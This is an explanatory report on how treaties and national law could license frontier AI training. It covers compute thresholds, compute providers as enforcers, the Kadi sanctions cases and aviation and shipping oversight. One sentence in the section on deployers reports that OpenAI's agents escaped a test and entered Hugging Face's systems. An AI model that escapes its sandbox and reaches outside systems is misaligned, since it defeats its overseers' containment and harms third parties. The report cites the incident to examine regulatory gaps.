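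Due diligence can apply without a new AI treaty because part of it comes from customary law, the unwritten rules that states accept as binding. But it is vague, requires no particular licence or penalty, and leaves a company's rights of appeal entirely to the national law the state adopts. The ICJ's climate opinion is not binding, although Cleary Gottlieb's *Implications from the ICJ's Climate Opinion for Sovereigns and Businesses* (2025) says it has substantial persuasive authority. A University of Auckland commentary notes that the opinion contains relatively little about private actors, which could be a strength because it keeps attention on governments. How far the duty covers damage by an AI model is unsettled. In climate law, a court can infer what reasonable care means from decades of treaties and scientific reports, but AI regulators have much less material to draw on.

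### A hypothetical breach, from treaty clause to complaint

Suppose states A, B and C agree on a licensing treaty for large training runs. As in the earlier example, the developer is based in A, trains its model in a data centre in B, and rents the machines from a provider based in C.

1. The treaty requires each party to license and supervise any run above 10²⁶ FLOP by a developer based in its territory. This makes A the licensing state. If the treaty had referred only to the "appropriate" state, A and B might each have waited for the other to act. The clause can also fail because it is too narrow, for example if it leaves out the developer's foreign subsidiaries.

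2. A's legislature makes unlicensed training an offence, appoints a regulator and gives it power to demand records and impose fines. This step fails if the bill never passes, or if the final text exempts "research" so broadly that most training qualifies.

3. The regulator licenses one run of up to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The developer must pause after every 10²⁶ to test whether the model can carry out cyberattacks, and must report the results. The licence will achieve little if the regulator lacks the staff to judge those tests. A condition that merely asks for "adequate" testing would also be hard to enforce in court.

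4. The developer skips the second test and continues to 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The provider's usage records suggest that the run is too large, but A's regulator may never see them if C's privacy law prevents disclosure. The developer could also split the work between two providers, so that neither of them sees the full amount.

5. A's regulator suspends the licence and fines the developer, which appeals to A's courts. The penalty can fail if ministers protect a company they regard as a national asset, or if a judge suspends the order during the appeal and the developer finishes the model in the meantime.

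6. B learns of the breach and complains to A. If the treaty requires only due diligence and A has investigated and punished the developer properly, A has probably kept its promise. If A ignored a warning from B's inspectors, A is itself in breach. If the treaty copies the Outer Space Treaty's rule on responsibility, A answers in both cases. But B may have nowhere to take the dispute. The Outer Space Treaty lets a worried state request consultations about another's planned activity, and it lets any party withdraw on a year's notice.

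B can easily find out whether A has passed a statute, since statutes are public, but it will have much more difficulty finding out whether A's regulator reads the test results. The treaty could reduce this problem by borrowing from the narcotics system. B would forbid its data centres to start a large run until the developer produced A's licence, and C's provider would report to both governments the computing power used. This would make a careless or dishonest regulator in A easier to detect, although B and C could not tell from usage records alone whether the developer had tested the model well.

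### EU regulations

An EU regulation applies to companies in every member state without needing a national statute. A directive, the EU's other main type of law, normally sets a result that each national legislature must achieve through its own legislation. The AI Act is a regulation, so the European Commission can enforce its rules on general-purpose models directly against a developer. Some international and supranational bodies deal even more closely with individual firms, as the European Central Bank does with large banks and the International Seabed Authority does with mining contractors.

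A company can challenge a Commission decision in the EU's General Court and then appeal on points of law to the Court of Justice. If the EU breaks a treaty with a non-EU country, that country can complain to the EU, and also to the member states if they have joined the same treaty.

This arrangement removes the risk that one of 27 parliaments will fail to act, though the Commission still relies on national enforcement procedures to collect an unpaid fine. It also depends on a legislature, a court and a body of law that European states built over decades, and on national judges who accept that EU law prevails over their own. A new AI organisation with members as different as the United States and China could not expect the same result just by writing "directly applicable" into its founding treaty.

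### Security Council listings and the Kadi case

The UN Security Council can also single out a person or company by name. UN members agree in the Charter to carry out the Council's decisions. Since 1999 the Council has used this power to freeze the assets of people and organisations linked to the Taliban and later al-Qaida. A committee of the Council's members decides whom to list and still adds names regularly. The UN Security Council's *Security Council ISIL (Da'esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Adds One Entry* (2026) records one added that March.

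A listing works as a prohibition, not a licence. Banks must block the listed party's funds, and national authorities punish banks that don't. A state that fails to impose the freeze breaches its duty under the Charter.

Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, spent more than a decade fighting a sanctions listing. The Security Council's sanctions committee listed him on 17 October 2001, at the request of the United States according to Diritti Comparati's *Kadi II, or the happy ending of K's trial*. Two days later the Commission froze his assets across the EU by adding his name to a regulation. Nobody gave him the evidence or a chance to answer it. He sued that December, and in 2005 the EU's lower court dismissed the case. It reasoned that the regulation only carried out a Security Council decision that left the EU no choice, so a court could check it only against the few rules of international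 law that no state may depart from.

The Court of Justice of the European Communities reversed that ruling in September 2008. Its press release, *The Court Annuls the Council Regulation Freezing Mr Kadi and Al Barakaat's Funds* (2008), explains that the court was reviewing the EU's regulation and not the UN resolution. The court accepted that the authorities need not warn someone before freezing his funds, since a warning would let him move the money. But they had to give him reasons as soon as possible afterwards and allow him to respond. The court annulled the freeze on Kadi and on Al Barakaat, a foundation based in Sweden, but kept it in place for up to three months so that the EU could correct its procedure.

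Kadi then received a summary of the UN committee's reasons, seven years after he was first listed. He sent comments on 10 November 2008, and on 28 November the Commission listed him again. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Yassin Abdullah Kadi, Re* (2013) records that the Commission, the EU Council and the United Kingdom defended the new listing with the support of twelve other member states, but the court ruled against them. It found one allegation too vague to answer, because it identified neither the firms involved nor the dates. The others were specific enough, but nobody had produced evidence for them. One well-supported reason would have been enough to uphold the listing. European Sanctions' *The ECJ's judgment in Kadi II* (2013) points out that the Commission had no evidence beyond the UN summary.

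The UN Charter and EU law each give their own obligations priority, so these judgments would have forced EU states to breach one or the other if the committee had kept Kadi on its list. But the committee had removed him in October 2012, nine months before the final judgment.

The UN has improved its own procedure since 2009, when the Council created an independent Ombudsperson to examine requests for removal. A removal that the Ombudsperson recommends takes effect after 60 days unless the committee unanimously rejects it or a member refers the case to the full Council. Malanjum (2024), in *Letter dated 27 September 2024 from the Ombudsperson*, reported that the committee had decided 102 requests through this process, granting 71 and refusing 31. Petitioners now have a much better chance of removal than Kadi had in 2001, but the Ombudsperson is not a court, and the Court of Justice held in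 2013 that the UN procedure still did not guarantee effective judicial protection. The Ombudsperson also depends on governments for evidence. In the two cases completed during the six months before the letter, seven states did not reply to the Ombudsperson's requests for information.

The Ombudsperson covers only the list for Islamic State and al-Qaida. People and companies on other UN sanctions lists apply for removal to an official called the Focal Point, whose role the Council strengthened in 2024. The United Nations' *Security Council Bolsters Mandate of Focal Point for Delisting* (2024) records Switzerland's regret that a committee would still not have to decide on every request.

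In principle, the Council could list an AI developer if it found a threat to international peace. It is unlikely to list a leading one, because the United States and China can each veto a resolution, and the existing committee decides by consensus. The Kadi judgments matter more for an AI authority that acts on secret intelligence from a member state. In an emergency, the authority could suspend a developer's licence without warning, but it would then have to explain its reasons and support at least one of them before a judge. The Court of Justice allows judges to examine confidential evidence and, if security requires, to give the other side only a summary. If the member state refused to share its evidence even with the judges, the authority might be unable to defend the suspension.

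## Which companies should be bound: developers, compute providers or chip suppliers?

A legislature that implements a licensing treaty has to decide which companies need a licence. It could require chip suppliers, compute providers, developers or deployers (companies that use a finished model in a product or in their own business) to hold one. Each knows different things about a model and can stop different activities, so the choice determines what a licence can achieve.

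### Four places to attach a licence

Chip supply is the most concentrated part of the industry. Nvidia designs most of the AI chips sold to other companies, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones. A government can therefore influence much of the market through very few firms, as the United States does with its export licences. But a supplier knows only who bought the chips and where they went. Unless the chips have built-in controls, the supplier can't tell what the buyer runs on them or switch them off, so it can only withhold future deliveries.

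Compute providers are more numerous. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) lists nine leading "hyperscalers", the companies with the largest data centres: Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Apple, Oracle, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Smaller specialists such as CoreWeave also rent out AI chips. A provider knows who its customers are, how many chips they use and for how long, and it can cut them off during a training run. It normally can't see their code or data.

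*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number of frontier developers in the United States at five to ten. China has several more. A developer knows the most about its model, including the training data and safety test results, and can change, delay or abandon it. It also has the strongest commercial reason to play down a problem.

Deployers include banks, hospitals and software companies, far too many for an international body to license one by one. But they control some things that developers can't. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) distinguishes the power to release a dangerous capability from the power to authorise a particular action inside a business. A bank that lets a model make payments can require an employee to approve each large transfer, which the model's developer cannot do for it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model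 (MAIAM)* (2026) criticises existing thresholds because they regulate what developers do but leave largely open who may obtain the capability afterwards.

But rules for deployers can come too late. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* points out that this and similar incidents happened before the AI involved had reached any customer. A licence for deployers would not have covered these incidents.

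| Company | How many | What it can observe | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip supplier | One dominant designer and one dominant manufacturer | Buyer and destination | Future deliveries |
| Compute provider | Nine leading firms in 2024, plus smaller ones | Customer's identity, number of chips, hours of use | A customer's access to computing power |
| Frontier developer | Five to ten in the United States in 2025, plus others, mainly in China | Training data, code and test results | Training, release and its own service |
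| Deployer | Very many | How the model behaves in its own systems | Particular uses |

If a licence depends on a model being safe, the developer is the obvious company to hold it, because only the developer can test the model thoroughly and fix it. But a regulator with no other source of information must trust the developer's account of whether a training run took place and how large it was. A compute provider can supply independent evidence of both.

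### Compute providers as intermediaries

Governments already use private companies to enforce rules on those companies' customers. Banks must check their clients and report suspicious payments, and airlines must verify passengers' identities and sometimes refuse to let them board. Heim and colleagues propose four similar roles for compute providers:

- As securers, providers protect models from theft. Their guards, firewalls and access controls are probably good enough against opportunistic thieves but not against well-funded hackers working for a state, so regulators may need to set a higher standard.
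- As record keepers, they retain information about large customers and how much computing power those customers use. They already collect most of it for billing. They would usually give it to a government only in response to a legal demand, but might have to report very large training runs automatically.
- As verifiers, they check who the customer is and whether its account of its work matches what the machines are doing.
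- As enforcers, they refuse or withdraw access if a developer lacks a licence or breaks its conditions.

Suppose a developer asks to rent 30,000 chips. The provider would first find out who ultimately owns the developer, as banks do for high-risk clients. It would then ask what the chips are for and, if the answer is a large training run, demand the licence. During the run, it would compare the developer's answer with the power the machines draw and the data they exchange. Training a frontier model is recognisable because tens of thousands of chips work at a fairly constant rate and communicate mostly with one another.

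Software can recognise such patterns, although its reliability in a commercial data centre is uncertain. On one set of test data, researchers distinguished ten types of AI workload with 95 per cent accuracy. Heim and colleagues warn that in most of this research, the researchers ran the workloads themselves, on only a few kinds of hardware. Even a 5 per cent error rate may be too high if each mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. The provider also can't confirm that a developer ran a particular safety test unless it sees confidential code or data. Secure hardware might eventually let the developer prove this without revealing anything else.

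The Biden administration began to build a system of this kind in 2023 with Executive Order 14110. The order required American compute providers to report foreign customers who trained models with more than 10²⁶ operations. It did not give the government explicit power to make a provider stop a run over concerns that the model might later be misused, and it left American developers to report their own runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which removed the legal framework that the proposal was meant to build on.

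Heim and colleagues also warn that one country's rules could drive customers and providers abroad. Developers rent computing power over a network, so they can move a training run without moving their staff, and those with the most to hide would have the strongest reason to do so. Some governments might offer looser rules to attract investment, as Ireland did with low corporate taxes. Heim and colleagues don't estimate how many customers would move, and they call for research on the question. Chinese companies have reportedly rented chips in South-East Asia, which suggests that some developers will go to third countries when they cannot buy chips themselves. A frontier developer has fewer places to go, because few data centres have tens of thousands of connected chips to rent.

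Reporting on a customer across a border may be difficult even if the customer stays. An American provider that gave the US government information about a European customer might breach EU privacy law, and the EU's highest court has already struck down two arrangements for transferring data to the United States. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could report to the customer's own government if it is an ally, and that government could then share some of the information with the United States. In the example of the three states, C's provider would report to A, the developer's home state, and A would pass an agreed summary to B and C.

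### How many chips does a run of 10²⁶ FLOP need?

Regulators use training compute as a rough proxy for a model's capability because developers can estimate it before training and compute providers can measure it. A compute threshold is useful only if training runs above it are large enough to notice.

Suppose a chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 40 per cent of that speed on average. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so it performs:

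10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 3.46 × 10¹⁹ operations a day

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP therefore takes:

10²⁶ ÷ (3.46 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

Training with 10²⁶ operations would take about 29,000 chips for 100 days, or 58,000 chips for 50 days. Reaching the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ would take a tenth as many, or 2,900 chips for 100 days. Heim and colleagues give a higher estimate for 10²⁶, about 60,000 Nvidia H100s for 90 days at 34 per cent use. However, if each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, 60,000 chips would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations under those conditions, and 38,000 would be enough to reach 10²⁶.

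Better chips reduce the number needed. If each were two and a half times as fast, 11,600 could finish the run in 100 days. The run would use the same number of operations, so a FLOP threshold would still apply, but more companies could afford to cross it. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the original run costs about $139 million. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that never became law, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and an amendment added a minimum training cost of $100 million. If better chips halved the cost to about $70 million, the same run would fall outside the amended bill.

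More efficient algorithms cause a different problem. Suppose a new training method produces an equally capable model with a third of the operations. The developer then needs only about 9,600 of the original chips for 100 days. Because its run of 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP is below the threshold, the developer could train a model as dangerous as its competitors' without a licence. The regulator could lower the threshold, but that would also catch companies that use older methods to train weaker models.

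A developer could also split the run between providers so that each sees only part of it. Heim and colleagues reply that regulators should set the threshold slightly above the compute used to train the largest existing models. A new generation usually needs about ten times as much compute as the last, so a developer would have to divide the next one among more than ten providers to stay below the threshold. Few providers have enough chips, and splitting the work that widely would make training slower and more expensive. This argument works well for the most advanced models, but it is weaker for models that need only two or three times the threshold, and those might still be dangerous.

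The developer could instead use three providers in turn, moving the partly trained model every 33 days. Each provider would see a very large cluster in use, but for only a third of the run. For this reason Heim and colleagues want providers to record the speed of computation as well as the total, and to share information in a form that protects customers' secrets. The speed threshold must also be low enough to cover such a cluster. Executive Order 14110 required companies to report clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, which equals 100,000 of the chips in this example, so a cluster of 29,000 would not have qualified.

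### Regulating the developer as a whole

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the rules to any company whose yearly spending on AI research and development, or on compute, exceeds a certain amount. They think a threshold based on a model is the wrong trigger. Ball co-wrote the paper before he joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

Part of their case is that model thresholds quickly become outdated. As compute gets cheaper, a fixed number covers more and more models that are no longer at the frontier, and even a regulator with the power to update it may struggle to choose a better one. What an AI system can do also depends less on a model's training than it once did. Developers combine several models, add "scaffolding" (software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps) and use more computing power to run the system. And some risks don't come from any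 one model. A spy can steal a developer's algorithmic secrets, or an employee can sabotage the systems meant to keep its models safe.

Under an entity-based rule, a developer that spends $3 billion a year on AI research would have duties all year round, whatever the size of its latest training run, while a university that trained one small model would have none. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open how strict those duties should be, and they accept that some could still apply to particular models. They also do not favour regulating only the uses of AI, because they think such rules can burden developers indirectly by making customers reluctant to adopt the technology.

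California's current law combines the two kinds of trigger, as National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Every frontier developer must report serious incidents, but only the large ones must publish a full safety framework. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors but few sales would therefore have lighter duties than an established company with an equally capable model, whereas a test based on research spending would treat them alike.

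A spending test would be harder to write into a treaty. A floating-point operation is the same in every country, but salaries, electricity prices, subsidies and accounting rules differ, so two developers doing identical work could fall on opposite sides of a dollar limit. Governments would need common rules for counting research costs, including those of subsidiaries, and a way to audit the figures. Compute providers could no longer tell from their own records whether a customer needed a licence. They would have to check the customer's name against a list of licensed developers, which is easier than analysing its workload but depends on each government listing its companies honestly.

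A treaty could also require a licence from any company that meets either a spending test or a compute test. The spending test would cover an established developer that has found a very efficient way to train, and the compute test would cover a newcomer that starts an unusually large training run. A small company with a very efficient method could still meet neither test.

### In-house data centres, open weights, heavy use and state projects

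Many leading developers own their data centres, as Google does, or have close financial ties to their provider, as Anthropic has with Amazon. Developer and provider then share an interest in fast progress, and a regulator can't treat the provider's records as independent evidence. Compute providers are therefore least useful as intermediaries for some of the most important developers. Heim and colleagues would apply the rules to a company's internal computing too. They suggest protection for whistleblowers, direct inspection, perhaps licences for compute providers, and a registry of sales and transfers of advanced chips. If the registry showed that a developer had bought 100,000 chips, and the developer reported a run that needed 5,000, inspectors would know to ask about the rest.

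Open-weight models are difficult to regulate because anyone can download them and the developer can't recall the weights after publishing them. A compute provider can close a customer's account but can't currently identify which model the customer is running without looking at the customer's code or data. A licence must therefore apply before publication, and the developer's home state is usually the only one able to enforce it. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* objects that the debate about access concentrates on closed models and neglects people's skills, scaffolding and access to infrastructure. Strict licensing of closed models would achieve little if an equally capable open model were available from another country. The supply of such open models may shrink, though. Business Standard's *AI export curbs blur the line between security and mercantilism*, a column from July 2026, cites reports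 that China's commerce ministry had talked to the country's technology companies about restricting exports of top models.

A developer can also use enormous amounts of computing power after the initial training, by refining the model further, running thousands of copies or giving it longer to work on each problem. A threshold for training compute misses much of this. Compute providers can probably detect when a customer runs a model on a very large scale, and Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger could count the cost towards a company's yearly total. A licence that applied only to public release would also miss a developer's use of its own models for research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's internal data in late 2026. It estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to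 WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, and its researchers believed that much of the increase came from the use of AI. California's law requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models.

State-run projects are the hardest to license. A national regulator would be judging its own government and might have no right to enter a military laboratory. Governments often exempt themselves in advance, as they did in the narcotics convention. They can also order a domestic compute provider to keep a project secret. A foreign chip supplier does not have to obey such orders, but it loses its influence once the state can make its own chips. To cover these projects, a treaty would have to limit the state itself and give other governments some way to verify compliance.

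### The case against licensing

Licensing lets officials decide who may build an important technology. Leicht's *Locked Down* describes the fear that governments will seek total control over AI and that intelligence agencies will take over AI policy from technology entrepreneurs. RUSI's article raises the related concern that treating access to AI as a security matter leaves almost everyone outside Silicon Valley and a small part of Washington with little say.

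The US government's export order on Anthropic in June 2026 supports these worries. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* describes the order as a licensing regime in practice, and an arbitrary one because officials had no agreed thresholds. The officials' existing dispute with Anthropic also made it hard to tell whether safety was the real motive. Transformer still thinks truly dangerous models probably need government oversight. A statute with published criteria and a right of appeal would address much of this criticism, though officials would still have to use their judgement.

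Established companies may also capture the regulator, shaping its decisions in their own favour. They can afford experts to help write the standards, and they benefit if the standards keep rivals out. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for legislation to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Such a law would bind Anthropic but might also protect it from newcomers. That possible advantage is a good reason not to let the leading companies write the tests, though it doesn't make his proposal wrong. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes cooling-off periods, panels that represent several groups, and technical experts inside the regulator to make it less dependent on companies for advice.

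The burden on small firms depends heavily on where the licensing threshold is set. A company that can spend $139 million on one training run can probably afford to apply for a licence. But if the threshold stays fixed while training costs fall, smaller companies will eventually need licences too, and an open-source project may have no revenue to pay for the paperwork. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that rules for compute providers and their customers could strengthen the hyperscalers. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* proposes lighter duties for less risky developers and regulatory "sandboxes", in which companies can experiment under supervision.

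Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University proposed an alternative to licensing in a paper published on 16 November 2026. As Biometric Update describes it, a developer would confidentially notify a regulator, assess the risks, reduce them and give different users different levels of access. For example, a security team at a power company might get the full model while the public got a restricted version. These duties would apply only if a model had serious cyber capabilities and exposure to harm was foreseeable. The assessment would cover the model as the developer intends to deploy it, and the developer would repeat it if the model was updated or the safeguards failed. Outside evaluators would have to disclose conflicts of interest and keep details of software vulnerabilities confidential.

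Fusco's plan would spare the maker of a translation model any paperwork and give officials less power to decide who may enter the market. But it would leave some of the most serious risks to other laws, since a model that could help someone make a biological weapon might have no special cyber capabilities. And unless the regulator can also order a delay, a developer could notify it and publish the weights the next day.

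*Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues for going further. It proposes starting with contracts under which AI laboratories accept outside supervision, and suggests that investors, insurers and cloud providers could refuse to deal with laboratories that don't. But a laboratory told to stop years of work could withdraw from the contract, restructure or move the work abroad. The paper concludes that lasting oversight of the most powerful systems needs licensing, compulsory reporting and sanctions set out in statute. This argument is stronger against voluntary supervision than against Fusco's plan, since a statute could also make notification compulsory and punish companies that fail to notify. Licensing adds most when a mistake can't be undone, such as publishing dangerous model weights. For models that a developer can withdraw within hours, notification backed by a power to suspend the service might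 be enough.

Neither approach prevents a developer from moving to a country without such rules. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* suggests loosely harmonising national rules and linking them to export controls, so that a developer that moved might lose its chip supply. Governments would then have to decide which countries supervise their companies well enough to keep receiving chips.

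## What do aviation, shipping and money-laundering rules show about judging states instead of firms?

In aviation, shipping and banking, international bodies assess how well states supervise their companies, using a common standard for each sector. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) does this for aviation, the International Maritime Organization (IMO) for shipping, and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) for banks' defences against money laundering. National authorities license the companies. Other governments or foreign banks, rather than the international body, penalise a state that falls short by refusing to deal with its companies. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack et al., 2023) uses these three bodies as models for an organisation that would certify states' oversight of AI.

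| | Aviation | Shipping | Money laundering |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who assesses the state** | ICAO | IMO | FATF and its regional partners |
| **Who licenses the company** | The airline's home state | The state whose flag the ship flies | The bank's home state |
| **Who can refuse entry** | Other states' aviation authorities | Port authorities | Foreign banks and their regulators |
| **Are each state's results public?** | Yes | Not without the state's consent | Yes |

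### How ICAO scores a state

ICAO, a United Nations agency with 193 member states, sets standards under the Chicago Convention of 1944, but national authorities license pilots, airlines and aircraft. The convention obliges states to recognise each other's certificates if the issuing state's requirements meet ICAO's minimum. Each government therefore has to trust the work of foreign regulators. ICAO began auditing those regulators in 1999, after a rise in accidents.

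The auditors work through a list of standard questions, 790 of them in the edition they used from 2022 to 2024. The questions cover eight "critical elements", from aviation legislation to the resolution of known safety problems. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* gives the formula for a state's score:

effective implementation (%) = satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions × 100

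If 700 questions apply to a state and its answers to 490 are satisfactory, it scores 70 per cent. Every question has the same weight, so a missing manual can lower the score as much as a missing inspection programme. ICAO calculates a separate score for the questions that matter most to operational safety.

The average score rose from 62.5 per cent in 2014 to 68.7 per cent in 2024, and ICAO put it at 69 per cent for 2025. States score much higher on law than on practice. In 2024 they scored 78 per cent on having adequate aviation legislation but only 57 per cent on resolving safety issues. In West and Central Africa the two figures were 83 and 36 per cent. A government can pass a model aviation law in one session of parliament, but it needs years to recruit and train inspectors, and airlines often pay them better.

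A state's oversight can also get worse. When ICAO compared each state's latest audit with the one before, it found that 50 states had improved, by an average of 21 points, and 39 had declined, by an average of 15. Audit results therefore go out of date, and ICAO cannot repeat audits often. It carried out 20 audit activities in 2025 and postponed seven, according to *USOAP Insight* (2026). The audit programme's new deputy director sees a need to explore time limits for old results, although ICAO has made no formal decision. Six states, including Somalia and Yemen, have never had an audit.

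Fatal accidents have fallen since 1999 despite much heavier traffic. ICAO attributes the decline partly to the audits and partly to better technology and other measures, but its comparison cannot separate their effects.

ICAO's most serious finding is a "significant safety concern", which means that a state lets a company keep using an approval without meeting the minimum requirements, creating an immediate risk to international aviation. ICAO publishes the finding but cannot ground the airline.

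### The American sanction

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started assessing foreign regulators after a foreign airliner crashed in New York in 1990. It now examines any country whose airlines fly to the United States, want to do so, or share flight codes with an American airline. It judges the country's regulator instead of individual airlines, and it applies ICAO's standards, not its own regulations. It puts countries that pass in Category 1 and those that fail in Category 2.

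Category 2 is milder than a ban. As the FAA's *IASA Results Definitions* explains, airlines that already fly to the United States may continue under closer surveillance, but they cannot add or change services. Airlines that have not yet started flying there cannot begin. Both can still offer the restricted services by hiring aircraft and crew from a properly supervised airline in another country, which puts those flights under a trusted regulator. American airlines also stop selling seats under their own codes on flights run by the listed country's airlines.

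India's case shows how an international finding can lead one state to penalise another. ETV Bharat's *FAA Completes Audit Of India's Aviation Safety Oversight Standards* (2026) reports that ICAO raised two significant safety concerns after an audit in December 2012. India resolved them by August 2013, but they prompted the FAA to make its own assessment that September. The FAA downgraded India from Category 1 in January 2014 and restored the rating in April 2015. The main reason for the downgrade was a shortage of flight operations inspectors, according to Hindustan Times' *US FAA to assess India's aviation safety oversight*. The FAA audited India again from 16 to 20 November 2026, and the result will take at least a few months.

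Mexico spent more than two years in the FAA's Category 2, from May 2021 to September 2023. *Federal Aviation Administration Returns Mexico to Highest Aviation Safety Status* (FAA, 2023) records that the agency sent experts several times to help correct the problems. In 2026 the FAA found 21 unresolved points among the 339 it checked, according to Uno TV's *México conserva Categoría 1 en seguridad aérea, pero enfrenta 21 observaciones*. The FAA plans to return in December and report in February 2027. The German news article *FAA-Herabstufung* reported in October that Mexico's transport minister had already promised the regulator a larger budget and 100 more operational staff. The threat of a downgrade was enough to produce a promise of more staff, which ICAO's audits find lacking.

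The sanction is credible because the FAA can enforce it without anyone else's agreement. Flights to the United States have to land at American airports, and the United States controls those airports and the airspace around them. The FAA loses little by refusing new routes, but the foreign airlines that lose business have a strong reason to press their own government for reform. In July 2026, Nigeria's regulator was seeking a new assessment while the Nigerian airline Air Peace planned flights to New York.

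A country that doesn't want those routes has little to lose. In April 2025, FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025) listed only Russia, Venezuela, Bangladesh and a group of small Caribbean states in Category 2. The United States had already closed its airspace to Russian airlines in 2022 because of the war in Ukraine.

The United States also decides by itself when a country has improved enough. Thailand resolved its significant safety concern with ICAO in 2017. According to The Star's *US reinstates Thailand's top aviation safety rating* (2025), the FAA kept it in Category 2 until April 2025. The delay may have been justified, since the FAA examines more than one concern, but Thai airlines could not use ICAO's finding to get US permission to fly. The European Union makes its own decisions too. Its blacklist names airlines and sometimes bans all those from one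 country. Passport News' *Partially Closed Skies* (2026) counts 154 airlines under a complete ban in June 2026, down from 169 a year earlier.

Barring AI models from a country's market protects it less than barring airlines from its airspace. The European Commission can order a model off the EU market, and China can block a foreign service, so a government could refuse models from states with weak oversight. That would hurt developers that want customers there, but it would not stop people from downloading open weights or affect models that developers use only internally. An unsafe airline has to fly into a country to endanger people on the ground, whereas a model can attack a foreign hospital's computers without being sold in that country.

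### When the trusted regulator fails: the 737 MAX

The FAA granted Boeing an amended certificate for the first 737 MAX on 8 March 2017, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). Boeing employees did much of the certification work. American law lets the FAA delegate such tasks to a manufacturer's staff, who act on the agency's behalf while the manufacturer pays their salaries. Good Morning America reported that critics saw this arrangement as creating a conflict of interest.

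The 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the nose down automatically based on a single sensor. Boeing did not classify it as safety-critical, which reduced the FAA's scrutiny and the training pilots needed. Faulty sensor readings triggered the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight on 10 March 2019. The crashes killed 189 and 157 people, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020).

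China grounded the MAX on 11 March, the day after the second crash. The same day, the FAA told other authorities that it still considered the aircraft airworthy. Singapore, the United Kingdom and the EU's aviation agency suspended flights on 12 March, and the FAA's acting head said that day that he saw no basis for doing so. Canada followed on 13 March, and the United States grounded the aircraft a few hours later.

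Foreign authorities normally rely on the country that certified an aircraft, because repeating the certification would be slow and expensive. In this case they had kept the power to stop doing so, and they could use it within a day. They didn't need to understand the software before acting, because two new aircraft of the same type had crashed in similar circumstances less than five months apart. That was reason enough to stop flights while investigators found the cause.

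The majority staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure later blamed Boeing's engineering assumptions and lack of transparency, along with "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" (*After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*, 2020). The FAA's head, Stephen Dickson, denied that the certification system was broken but accepted that it could improve.

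A better ICAO score would probably not have given anyone a warning. States do best on airworthiness, averaging 82.5 per cent in 2024. Auditors ask whether a regulator has procedures, qualified staff and a way of supervising the people it delegates work to. They do not re-examine the design of a particular aircraft. Since August 2026 they have also had new questions on safety management, and their training on these questions emphasises the difference between having a process and applying it. The changes should help, but the audits still assess the regulator.

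The loss of trust continued after the FAA approved Boeing's repairs in November 2020. The EU's aviation agency did its own review before approving the aircraft in January 2021, and Chinese airlines did not resume regular passenger flights until 2023.

An AI regulator would also be tempted to delegate to developers, whose staff know their models best and can earn far more than civil servants. Other states that had accepted the regulator's approval would need the right to withdraw that acceptance at once, and some would need enough experts to check a repaired model themselves. They could block a hosted service as quickly as China grounded the MAX. However, a dangerous model may be harder to notice than two similar air crashes, because the victim of an AI-assisted cyberattack may not know which model the attacker used, or that one was involved at all.

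### Flags of convenience and port inspection

An airline usually has to get its licence from the country where it is based, but a shipowner can choose which country registers a ship. Every merchant ship needs a nationality, and the state that grants it, the flag state, is responsible for certifying and inspecting the ship. Some states run "open registries" that accept foreign owners for a fee. Three of these states, Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, account for more than 40 per cent of the world's shipping capacity. A private company in Virginia runs Liberia's registry. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state but does not define the term.

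A registry that earns money from each ship may hesitate to offend the owner. If the registry insists on expensive repairs, the owner can move the ship to a more lenient flag, often within days. Most flag states also leave technical inspections to private classification societies, which the owner pays.

The IMO, another UN agency, has audited all its member states on a seven-year cycle since 2016. It publishes the lessons in summaries that leave out the countries' names. The audits may help a government that wants to improve, but an owner, an insurer or a port cannot use an anonymous summary to avoid a bad flag. The IMO cannot impose penalties itself either.

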